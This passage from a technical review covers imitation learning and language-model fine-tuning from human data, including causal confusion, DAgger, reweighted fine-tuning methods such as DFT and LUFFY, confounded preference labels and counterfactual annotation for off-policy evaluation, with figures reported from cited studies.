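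The method assumes that the noise is added to the action and that the analyst knows an upper limit on how long the noise lasts. Shao and colleagues say the method doesn't suit every setting, and they single out healthcare, where hidden factors usually act in more complicated ways.

### Copying the wrong cause

A clone can fail even if it sees everything the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. But when the model is driving, the light stays off until the model brakes, so it may never brake.

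The previous action can mislead a model in the same way. Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second while a car waits ten seconds at a red light. The driver's action changes in only one frame in 100. A model that repeats the last action is right 99% of the time but never drives off. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

De Haan and colleagues tested how access to the previous action affects imitation in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but some networks also received the previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. The networks given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as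 the others or never matched them. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

The same pattern appeared in an earlier experiment with a realistic driving game, whose results de Haan and colleagues reprint. The experiment compared a model that received the car's past positions with one that did not.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
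| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model that predicted less accurately drove better on all three measures, although the number of collisions varied widely between runs. Held-out accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a clone will act.

Recent robots have the same problem. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on four tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key without opening the same one twice. They compared four policies. The first saw only the current camera images, and the second also saw a series of past images. The third saw the same images as the second and was also trained to predict its past actions. The fourth saw the current images and those from a few key moments, such as the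 opening of a drawer, which a separate AI model had picked out.

| Success rate | Drawer search | Two handfuls of marshmallows | Swapping mugs | Stacking puzzle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current images | 11.1% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 14.4% |
| Added history | 0.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 21.0% | 12.8% |
| History and past actions | 0.0% | 35.0% | 40.0% | 52.0% | 31.8% |
| Key moments | 33.3% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 56.0% | 53.6% |

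With the added history, the robot sometimes went through the motion of dropping marshmallows into the bowl with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

Sobol Mark and colleagues argue that the main cause is coverage. Demonstrators rarely make mistakes, so the recordings contain few histories like the ones a robot's mistakes create. This resembles a failure of overlap, except that the gap is in situations rather than actions. Strong evidence for their explanation comes from a simulated password-typing task, in which they also trained the network to report how many buttons it had pressed, the information it needed to remember. It became better at this on new demonstrations, but on its own attempts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and its success rate from 56% to 19%.

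More demonstrations can solve this problem. On the mug task, extra demonstrations at first made the policy with the added history worse, but with enough of them, that policy caught up with the one that used key moments. However, no number of demonstrations would let a copier learn which box holds the prize. Misleading inputs are still a problem with larger pretrained models. *What Matters, When?* (2026) cites evidence that robot policies built on them react to irrelevant things in view.

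### What an expert can correct

If the expert is still available, they can fill the gaps in coverage. In DAgger, the best-known method, the model acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the model is retrained with those answers added to the data. These steps are then repeated. The model learns to recover from its own mistakes, which rarely appear in the original recordings.

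The classic argument is that a clone's errors build up. Suppose a clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, and one error can lead it into unfamiliar situations where it keeps failing. Its total loss can then grow in proportion to $H^2\epsilon$. With DAgger, the loss grows in proportion to $\mu H\epsilon$, where $\mu$ is small if the expert can easily recover from a mistake. For 20 steps and a 1% error rate, the two quantities are 4 and $0.2\mu$.

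An expert can also help identify which inputs matter. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then asked the expert about situations where the subsets disagreed most. This worked in the two control tasks with far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds for one and tens of thousands for the other. It failed in the Atari games, where trying out different subsets and comparing their scores worked better.

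When the expert has information the copier lacks, the copier needs corrections from the expert. Suppose the copier may open a second box if the first contains a frog. The recordings don't show what to do next, because the expert never opened the wrong box. An expert who watches the copier can point to the other box. But corrections during training can't improve the copier's first guess in a new game, which is still right only half the time.

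In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) question whether accumulated errors explain the benefit of interaction for language models. They created each expert by further training the same base model that the student started from, so the student could represent the expert's policy. On arithmetic and mathematics problems, students that cloned the expert's answers performed as well as the expert. Training students on their own answers, scored by the expert's probabilities, gave no further gain.

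Interaction can help when the student isn't capable of copying the expert. Suppose an expert solves problems by a short method 99% of the time and a long method 1% of the time, and the student can only manage the long one. Of 1,000 recorded solutions, only about ten show the student something it can use. Zhang and colleagues proved that in the worst case the shortfall of any method that learns from $N$ recordings is at least proportional to

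$$\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{C\log|\Pi|}{N}\Big\},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the student could adopt. $C$ is the largest ratio between the best student policy's probability of an answer and the expert's, which is 100 in this example. This limit applies even to a single decision, where errors have no time to accumulate.

If the student can try the long method and receive a score for it, it no longer depends on a rare example to learn it. But the expert's probabilities must favour the student's better answers, and a strong expert may not be a good teacher. In one test, learning from one expert raised a student's average score on a mathematics competition from 25.0% to 32.8%, while learning from another raised it to 27.1%.

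The experts in this study were AI models, for which the probability of any answer can be computed. A doctor or moderator can't supply those probabilities, but can say what they would have done in the student's place, as DAgger requires. That correction would not help the student if it relied on a skill the student lacks.

If no expert is available, the model may be able to learn from its own results. Balazadeh and colleagues use the recordings to estimate how common each hidden situation is, such as each way that students learn. The model then acts as if one of the likely situations were true, observes the reward and updates the probability of each situation. In simulations with a ten-armed slot machine and in longer tasks, this worked better than cloning or learning from scratch. It assumes that the experts were close to optimal and that the hidden situation stays the same while the model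 learns. It also needs rewards from new decisions, so a school would have to let the model try different ways of teaching on real students.

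## How does language-model training handle human text of unknown probability?

In the sepsis records, doctors chose among 25 dose combinations, and an analyst could estimate how often they chose each one by pooling similar patients. Text offers far more choices. A writer with ten reasonable options for each of 100 words has $10^{100}$ possible answers. An annotator writes one of them, and a training dataset usually holds only one or a few answers to each question.

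Pooling still works up to a point. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. A model trained on many people's answers is therefore an estimate of their logging policy. But small errors multiply across tokens, so if the model's probability for every token is 1% too high, its probability for a 500-token answer is too high by a factor of about 145. Developers mostly work around the missing probability instead of estimating it, and the workaround depends on the kind of training.

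### Fine-tuning as weighted reinforcement learning

*Supervised fine-tuning* is behaviour cloning for text. A developer starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and adjusts its parameters to make the demonstrations more likely, by minimising the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the demonstrated answer to the prompt $x$.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes each answer more likely in proportion to its reward. The average update is

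$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrote fine-tuning in this form. For one prompt, the fine-tuning update is

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf 1\{y=y^*\}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Only the term for $y^*$ is nonzero, and its probability cancels. Fine-tuning is therefore equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else, with each success weighted by $1/\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$. If the model gives the demonstration a probability of 0.01, the weight is 100.

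Wu and colleagues argue that such weights make training unstable and encourage memorisation. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes gradient explosion. But the weight of 100 applies only when the update is written as if the model generated its own answers. The model would produce this continuation once in 100 tries, so the continuation's average influence would be $0.01\times100=1$. In actual fine-tuning, the text comes from the dataset and every demonstration has a weight of 1. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the update this way.

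Unlikely tokens have more influence on fine-tuning than likely ones. A model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the demonstrated token has probability $p$, fine-tuning pushes its score up in proportion to $1-p$. The push is 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01 and 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9, and it never exceeds 1.

The weight also doesn't depend on the human's probability of writing the text, because its denominator is the model's probability. Inverse propensity weighting would divide by the human's probability. Because fine-tuning doesn't, the model learns common human answers more strongly than rare ones, even if both are equally good.

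The reward of 1 or 0 is only one way to describe fine-tuning. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved that fine-tuning is also equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain a demonstrator's choices. In this description, every token has its own reward. They used the inferred rewards for further training and improved on the fine-tuned models, although language models had written the demonstrations. We can't tell from the mathematics alone whether the weight $1/\pi_\theta$ is a flaw, so the case for removing it depends on experiments.

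### What happens when the weights change

Wu and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. This cancels the inverse probability and changes the push from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$, so an unlikely token has almost no influence. Wu and colleagues trained several models on 100,000 maths problems with worked solutions and averaged their accuracy over five tests.

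| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |

DFT did worse when the demonstrations contained facts. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10,000 medical exam questions. Its average score on three medical tests was 31.4% before training, 33.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 29.2% after DFT. They attribute the drop to a feedback loop in which DFT favours demonstrations that already have a high probability under the model, which makes them more probable still. Training therefore concentrates on a shrinking part of the data, and the model drifts away from its starting point.

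Adding a penalty for that drift raised DFT's score to 42.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same penalty scored only 31.0%, so the gain depended on combining the penalty with DFT. With 100,000 questions, DFT overtook ordinary fine-tuning without any penalty, scoring 38.1% to 35.7%. Its weakness on facts may therefore be due mainly to small datasets.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, point out that an unlikely token may contain something new and useful, or may be a mistake or just an unusual wording. They also note that DFT and similar methods can weaken a token's effect on training but can't reverse it. Their method, SCALE, begins with ordinary fine-tuning and freezes the result. It then chooses how strongly to apply each part of the change fine-tuning made, allowing negative strengths, to make the model's predictions as certain as possible. On maths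 tests, SCALE beat DFT by 5.0, 6.1 and 1.9 percentage points for three models.

Gan and colleagues shrink the weight only for tokens below a probability threshold. They also add seven other answers to each demonstration, three from a larger model and four from the model in training, and reward the better ones. The smallest model they trained scored 70.5% on one maths test with this method, compared with 64.4% with DFT and 60.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. A different model scored 44.8% on the same test, slightly below the 46.5% it reached with ordinary fine-tuning. Since the method also learns from scored answers, its gains don't show the effect of the weights alone.

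### Assuming that the demonstrator was certain

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls training off-policy if the text comes from outside and on-policy if the model wrote it. Some methods combine the two, because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from. These methods need the probability that the demonstrator would write the outside text, to put that text on the same scale as the model's own.

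One example is LUFFY, the method in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025). For each maths problem, the model writes seven solutions and the researchers add one from outside. A program checks the final answers, and each solution's *advantage* is its reward relative to the group average. Each token of the outside solution should be weighted by $\pi_\theta/\mu$, where $\pi_\theta$ and $\mu$ are the model's and the demonstrator's probabilities of writing that token, but LUFFY sets $\mu=1$. *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does the same, citing LUFFY.

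Taken literally, $\mu=1$ means that the demonstrator would have written exactly this solution every time. Correct weights would divide by the true $\mu$ and cancel it, as in inverse propensity weighting. Dividing by 1 instead leaves $\mu$ in the average weighted reward, which for whole solutions is $\sum_y\mu(y\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$. Suppose a demonstrator solves a problem by method A 80% of the time and method B 20% of the time, and both are correct. If the model is equally likely to use either method, A contributes four times as much to this average as B.

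The convention of setting $\mu=1$ changes a single token's weight most when the demonstrator had a real choice. If the demonstrator chose a token with probability 0.25 and the model gives it 0.2, the correct weight is 0.8, but the convention makes it 0.2. If no other token was possible, the convention gives the correct weight. It also prevents any weight from exceeding 1. The floor in Strehl and colleagues' estimator likewise adds bias to improve stability, and setting $\mu=1$ amounts to raising that floor to its maximum of 1.

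Wu and colleagues mention an earlier method, GOLD, that gave each of $N$ demonstrations a probability of $1/N$. Using any constant probability has the same effect as using 1, except that it changes the total weight of the demonstrations.

With $\mu=1$, a demonstration with an advantage of 1 produces the same update as DFT. Yan and colleagues found that this update reinforced tokens that were already likely and neglected unlikely ones, and that the model's answers quickly stopped varying. They replaced the weight $p$ with $p/(p+0.1)$, which gives unlikely tokens more influence. The last column below follows from their formula.

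| Model's probability of the token | Push in ordinary fine-tuning | Push in DFT, or with $\mu=1$ | Push with LUFFY's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

Wu and colleagues deliberately reduce the influence of unlikely tokens, while Yan and colleagues try to restore some of it. Both could be right for their own data. LUFFY's solutions came from a stronger model and had passed a check of the final answer, so an unlikely token probably reflected a new skill more often than an error.

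LUFFY scored 6.4 points higher on average than earlier reinforcement learning methods over six maths tests, and 6.2 points higher on tests of other subjects. Fu and colleagues compared methods trained on the same 46,000 problems. Reinforcement learning alone averaged 49.3% over five maths tests, ordinary fine-tuning 54.3%, LUFFY 55.5% and SRFT about 59%. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy the solutions, therefore achieved most of LUFFY's gain over reinforcement learning alone.

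These gains don't measure how much the convention of setting $\mu=1$ lowers performance. Fu and colleagues removed two other weights from SRFT, which lowered its score by 4.0 and 2.9 points, but they kept $\mu=1$ throughout.

The demonstrator in both studies was DeepSeek-R1, a language model whose parameters are public, so its probabilities were missing only because nobody had computed them. Yan and colleagues give two practical reasons for not doing so. The two models split text into different tokens, and setting $\mu=1$ lets anyone use an existing dataset without further computation. A human solution has no such probability to compute. The best available substitute would be an estimate from a model fitted to human solutions, and its errors would build up over a long text. Neither study tested $\mu=1$ on human demonstrations.

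### Two probabilities behind a preference label

Many developers also train on preferences. A model writes two answers to a prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. Software can record the model's probability of writing an answer, but nobody records the annotator's probability of preferring it.

For off-policy evaluation, the first is the propensity and the second is part of the reward. Suppose a chatbot gives answer A with probability 0.2, and annotators prefer A to some fixed alternative 70% of the time. To evaluate a new chatbot that gives A with probability 0.6, an analyst weights each record of A by $0.6/0.2=3$. The 70% is A's mean reward, and the analyst estimates it from the labels. Reward models usually assume that it depends on a difference in scores:

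$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

A preference of 70% corresponds to a difference of about 0.85.

*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to adapt the standard estimators (the reward model, inverse propensity weighting and the doubly robust estimator) to such logs. In its setting, a model ranks several answers, a person reorders them, and the reward is 1 if both put the same answer first. The paper also gives a way to reduce the noise if a person's ranking doesn't depend on the order in which the answers appear. An analyst can then weight by the probability of the set of answers instead of the ordered list. For example, if the list contains all seven possible answers, there are 5,040 orders but only one set, so every weight is 1.

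They tested this on 500 prompts with seven answers each, using one language model's probabilities (Phi-3's) as the propensities. Weighting by sets was the most accurate method for lists of more than two answers, and ordinary weighting was the least accurate at every list length. The reward model did well for pairs because the mean rewards of the best two answers were close to 0.5 for most prompts, so a constant guess of 0.5 was nearly right.

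### When users judge answers to their own prompts

Confounding can occur even when the answer's propensity is known, because the person who writes the prompt often judges the answers too, as on a public chatbot. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices may predict that everyone who asks a specialised question prefers technical answers.

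Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this with a public dataset in which some annotators had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The two groups had written different kinds of prompt. Other researchers had added artificial labels for how each group would have judged the other's prompts. With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often an annotator's aim matched the type of prompt, from 50% of the time (no confounding) to 100%. They trained reward models on 30,000 comparisons at each level and tested them on new comparisons.

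| Aim matches prompt in training | Simple model, matching prompts | Simple model, other prompts | Adversarial model, matching prompts | Adversarial model, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 58.4% | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

The adversarial model has a separate output for each aim, and its training discourages it from using features that reveal which group a prompt came from. It helped at every level except the last, where each group had judged only its own kind of prompt and no design did much better than chance.

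Accuracy on matching prompts rose as the confounding got worse. A developer who tested the reward model on held-out data from the same users would see accuracy improve while the model got worse at everything else.

The researchers told every model which aim each user had, so the failure at 100% came from a lack of overlap. The data contained no helpfulness judgements of the other group's prompts. Real datasets seldom record the aim, which makes the problem harder. One remedy is to ask people for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated robot tasks, including one where the preferred object was always larger and a particular colour. Reasons such as "it picks up the large box" made the reward model up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when conditions changed.

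### How much annotators decide for themselves

Even with randomly assigned prompts, a label depends on what the annotator considers important. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how much freedom this gives annotators in two safety datasets. They had GPT-4o judge which of two answers each of 21 chatbot principles favoured. In 15–20% of pairs the principles conflicted, so the annotator had to decide which mattered more. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either answer.

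When the principles did agree, human annotators still chose the other answer in 28.9% of cases in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, but that word may be too strong. The datasets came without a full list of guiding principles, so the annotators weren't necessarily applying these 21, and some disagreements may be GPT-4o's mistakes. When GPT-4o acted as the annotator, it went against the principles less than 1% of the time, which is unsurprising because it was also the judge.

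The reward model learns the average annotator's priorities if annotators receive prompts at random, as the doctors on the two-doctor ward received patients. But if annotators choose their own prompts, their priorities become another confounder.

### Demonstrations of facts the model does not know

An annotator's knowledge is also a hidden variable. A knowledgeable annotator states facts confidently and is usually right, like the expert who always opened the box with the prize. A model trained on the annotator's text can learn to write just as confidently without having the same knowledge.

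Suppose annotators answer 95% of questions and write "I don't know" for the other 5%, while the model has learned the answers to only 60%. If the model copies the annotators' rate regardless of which answers it has learned, it will state a guess as fact for $0.4\times0.95=38\%$ of questions. If it says "I don't know" only when it hasn't learned the answer, but still only 5% of the time, it will guess on 35%. Both happen even though the annotators were honest, because the demonstrations show when the annotators were unsure rather than when the model should be.

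This argument is about ideal imitation, and real training could do better or worse. Fine-tuning can also teach the missing facts. In Zhu and colleagues' study, ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 medical questions raised the average score by 2.0 points, and their own method raised it by 10.7. But on the test that matched the training questions, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score from 33.8% to 33.3%, though the score recovered with more data.

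Neither result directly measures false assertions. The medical tests are multiple-choice and count only correct answers, so a lucky guess scores the same as knowledge and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Even the best model was wrong on 58% of the questions. A direct test would sort the training facts by whether the model already knew them, fine-tune one copy on each group, and count how often each copy answered new questions falsely instead of declining to answer.

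DFT's weighting could teach a model to sound sure without teaching it the answer. Suppose a demonstration reads "She was born in Lyon", and the model gives the first four words high probabilities but gives "Lyon" only 0.01. Ordinary fine-tuning has a large effect on "Lyon", so the model begins to learn the fact along with the confident phrasing. DFT has about a hundredth of that effect on "Lyon" but still reinforces the phrasing. This problem would fit DFT's poor result on the smaller medical dataset, though Zhu and colleagues' explanation fits it too.

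SCALE has a related risk because it rewards certainty. Li and colleagues analyze a choice between two answers and show that reducing uncertainty helps if the model already gives the correct answer a higher probability, but does harm if the wrong answer is more probable. The wrong answer may well be more probable when the model has never learned the fact.

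## How should human decisions be recorded so that they can be learned from?

A hospital or an online platform can repair several faults of an ordinary log by adding a few fields to it.

| Field | What it lets an analyst do | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Compare strict and lenient colleagues, and notice when habits change | Confounding, if people pick their own cases |
| What was on the screen, and when | Build a context from what the person could have known at the time | Facts noticed at the bedside, and items on the screen that nobody read |
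| How the case arrived (rota, queue or own choice) | Judge whether assignment was close to random | Assignment that was not random |
| Options considered and rejected | Tell a rare action from an impossible one | How often the person would choose each option |
| Any rule in force, and departures from it | Set propensities to 0 or 1 where people followed the rule | Outcomes of the actions the rule forbids |

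The first field should also show whether a person or a machine decided. In the tutoring logs that Girard and colleagues studied, the fitted logging policy combines the system's rule with the students' own choices. If the log showed who chose each exercise, an analyst could fit the two separately.

Exact times matter as much as the values, as the errors from four-hour steps in the sepsis studies showed. A free-text field for anything else that mattered can add a hidden factor to the context. On the one-doctor ward, though, that would eliminate overlap, and better records can't make up for a lack of variation in the decisions.

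### Why not ask people for their probabilities?

A doctor who gives a probability is usually describing how confident she is, not how often she would act. Suppose she is 70% sure that a treatment is right for each of 100 patients with the same chart. She treats all of them, because 70% is more than half, and 60 survive. The propensity of treatment is 1, so the correct estimate of survival if everyone is treated is 60%. An analyst who divides by the stated 0.7 gets 86%. The stated 0.3 for no treatment is even more misleading, because an analyst could take it to mean that such patients sometimes go untreated, when none did.

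A person's forecast of their own behaviour, made before the decision, comes closer. If the doctors in the severity example had correctly forecast a 90% chance of treating each severe patient and 10% for each mild one, weights based on those forecasts would have given the true 77.5% for treating everyone, because the forecasts would have reflected the severity missing from the log. But this requires people to know how inconsistent they are. It is safer to treat the stated number as another context variable and estimate from the log how often people who state it go on to act. In the first example, the analyst would find that the doctor always treats when she says 70%.

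### Adding randomness around a judgement

The simplest way to use a random number generator to get known probabilities, without overruling anyone, is to assign cases to people at random and save the assignment probabilities. These are propensities for who decides, not for what they decide. They can be used to evaluate policies for who should handle which cases. Comparisons of strict and lenient reviewers also need this random assignment.

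A computer can also choose at random when a decision-maker rates the options equally. Suppose a doctor thinks treatment A is better for 400 of 1,000 patients, B is better for 300, and the two are equally good for the other 300. If she gives A to the last group out of habit, the log has no outcome under B for 700 patients, so the assumption-free range for a policy of always giving B is 0.7 wide. If a computer chooses at random for that group instead, the range shrinks to 0.4, as long as she rates the treatments before seeing the computer's choice and the log includes her ratings. Comparisons within the group are free of confounding because nothing she noticed about the patients can influence the choice, but they apply only to patients about whom she was undecided. A hospital would still need ethical approval, and usually the patients' consent.

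Random second reviews help distinguish inconsistent decisions from decisions based on information missing from the log. A hospital could pick 5% of cases at random and have another doctor examine the patient and decide without knowing the first decision. In the severity example, the propensity given the chart was 0.5, so two doctors who chose at random would disagree about half of the patients. Two doctors who both saw the severity and decided independently would disagree about only $2\times0.9\times0.1=18\%$. A disagreement rate near 18% rather than 50% would indicate that most of the apparent randomness came from something the doctors could see and the log lacked. When the two doctors disagree, the hospital can toss a coin to choose between their decisions, which gives each option a known propensity of 0.5 in those cases.

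### Peer review, where the probabilities are known

Some computer science conferences already randomise which reviewers get each paper, because groups of reviewers had conspired to get each other's papers and praise them. Their algorithm caps the probability of assigning any reviewer to any paper. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) uses the resulting probabilities to evaluate whether other assignment rules would have been better. Its data come from a workshop with 95 papers and 35 reviewers, where the cap was 0.5, and a conference with 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers, where it was 0.52.

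Here the action is assigning a reviewer to a paper, and the reward is the reviewer's self-reported expertise on that paper. Because the assignment probabilities were known, the researchers could use inverse propensity weighting. A reviewer-paper pair in the log counts double if it had a 0.5 chance of being assigned and would be certain to be assigned under the new rule.

The workshop had given equal weight to reviewers' bids for papers and to the similarity between a paper and the reviewer's own work. Raising the weight on similarity to between 0.75 and 0.9 significantly increased average expertise, and estimating this increase required no assumption about unseen pairs. Above 0.9, the new rule chose too many pairs that had been impossible under the old one. At the conference, such pairs made the bounds useless unless the researchers assumed either that similar pairs have similar outcomes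 or that a better match never lowers expertise. The second assumption failed in about a quarter of the comparisons they could check, so it is doubtful for individual pairs.

Removing the cap and always using the best-scoring assignment, instead of randomizing, would have changed reviewers' average expertise only slightly at either venue, presumably because the next-best reviewer is often nearly as good. But reviewers rated their own expertise, and these ratings are an imperfect guide to the quality of their reviews.

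Human overrides complicated even this analysis, because the workshop's organisers changed three assignments by hand after the draw. Saveski and colleagues treated the cancelled reviews as missing and ignored the replacements, since no known process had produced them. A hospital that randomises its rota should therefore save the original draw as well as every swap.

### Which probabilities to choose

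Douglas and colleagues worked out which logging probabilities make inverse propensity weighting most accurate. If the designer knows nothing about the target policy or the rewards, choosing uniformly at random minimises the worst-case error. If only the target policy is known, the designer should log with the target policy itself. If both are known and rewards are 0 or 1, the best choice is

$$\mu^*(a\mid x)\propto\pi(a\mid x)\sqrt{m(x,a)},$$

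where $m(x,a)$ is the mean reward, as before. For several candidate policies, the square root of the average of $\pi(a\mid x)^2$ replaces $\pi(a\mid x)$.

In one of their examples, two actions have mean rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, and the target policy takes them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The formula gives logging probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. Compared with logging under the target policy, this lowers the variance by 24% and raises the average reward during logging from 0.18 to 0.30, so a good design can benefit users as well as the analyst. The gain depends on the estimator, though. With a doubly robust estimator and an accurate reward model, only the noise in the rewards matters. That noise is the same for both actions here, so logging with the target policy would be best.

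The theory is for recommender systems, so with human decisions it can be applied only to the parts a computer chooses at random, such as assignments and tie-breaks. It also assumes overlap, which can cause serious harm in medicine. In the earlier example, where a low dose cut the survival of severe patients from 40% to 20%, giving it to a random 5% of 1,000 such patients would cause about ten more deaths.

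*SAYER* (Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a Microsoft system that decides how long to wait for an unresponsive machine before rebooting it. To collect data, the system waited the maximum of ten minutes in 35% of cases, during which customers' virtual machines could be down. Saving the probability of every choice lets engineers learn from the other 65% too, so they can use the maximum wait less often. A long wait is also especially informative because it shows what would have happened with every shorter wait. The same is true of some human decisions. For example, a platform that leaves a disputed post up for a day also learns how many complaints the post would have drawn if it had been removed after an hour.

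### Asking experts what would have happened

When trying an action would be too dangerous, an analyst can ask an expert to predict its outcome, which is called *counterfactual annotation*. Tang and Wiens (2023) showed in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* that adding these predictions to the log as new records causes bias. Suppose two kinds of patient are equally common, and the reward is always 1 for the first kind and 0 for the second, whatever the treatment. Every policy is then worth 0.5. If the log has one record of each kind and an annotation is added for the first kind, two-thirds of the data describe the first kind, and the estimate becomes 2/3.

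Their estimator instead divides each record's total weight of 1 between the real outcome and the annotations. If $s_i(a)$ is the share for action $a$, and $g_i(a)$ is the annotation or, for the action taken, the real reward, the estimate is

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a s_i(a)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x_i)}{\mu^+(a\mid x_i)}\,g_i(a),\qquad \sum_a s_i(a)=1,$$

where $\mu^+(a\mid x)$ is the average share that action $a$ receives in context $x$. If every untaken action has an annotation and all shares are equal, this reduces to

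$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,g_i(a).$$

The result no longer depends on the propensities, which is very convenient for human logs, but it does depend on what the annotator knows. In the severity example, 63.5% of treated patients survived, and 91.5% of the untreated would have survived with treatment. An annotator who had seen the patients could supply the 91.5%, and averaging the two figures would give the correct survival rate for treating everyone, 77.5%. An annotator who had only the charts could at best predict 77.5% for the untreated, which would lower the estimate for treating everyone to 70.5%. The same calculation for treating no one gives 75%, so the two policies would still be ranked in the wrong order.

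Tang and Wiens tested the estimator on 50 simulated logs of sepsis treatment with 1,000 patients each. The annotations came from the simulator, not from clinicians.

| Annotations | Error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.113 |
| Perfect, added as new records | 0.128 |
| Perfect, sharing each record's weight | 0.013 |
| Assuming the old policy continues afterwards | 0.070 |
| The same, corrected with a model of the illness | 0.028 |

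To give a perfect annotation in a sequence, a doctor must predict what would happen if the new policy made every later decision, which few doctors could do. The last two rows are more realistic, since doctors know more about how patients fare under usual care.

Biased annotations can do more harm than good. With equal shares, an annotator who is 10 percentage points too optimistic about an action that doctors take 20% of the time adds 8 points to the estimate for a policy of always taking it. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to include annotations in a doubly robust estimator and proves that using them only in the reward model keeps the estimate unbiased, because the weighted real outcomes correct the annotators' mistakes. The proof requires known propensities, which human logs lack, and overlap, which they often lack too.

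Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with real hospital records in *APRIL*. The propensities were unknown, so they used a reward model alone. Language models predicted patients' potassium or sodium levels after doses they had not received, and a formula turned each level into a reward. These annotations cut the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium when the log came from low-dose patients and the target policy from high-dose patients. They helped little when the two policies were nearly the same. The improvement levelled off after about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium. These results may not apply to sepsis, because a blood level a few hours later is much easier to predict than survival.

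### How many annotations are worth buying?

Expert time is expensive, and Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, studied how to spend it. They use annotations only in the reward model and assume known propensities, so annotators' errors add variance instead of bias. For one action in one context, with $n$ real records and $k$ annotations, the contribution to the error is proportional to

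$$\frac{k^2\varepsilon^2+(1-\mu)\,(n\sigma^2+k\sigma_g^2)}{(n+k)^2},$$

leaving aside interactions between actions. Here $\varepsilon$ is the annotators' bias, and $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_g^2$ are the variances of real rewards and annotations.

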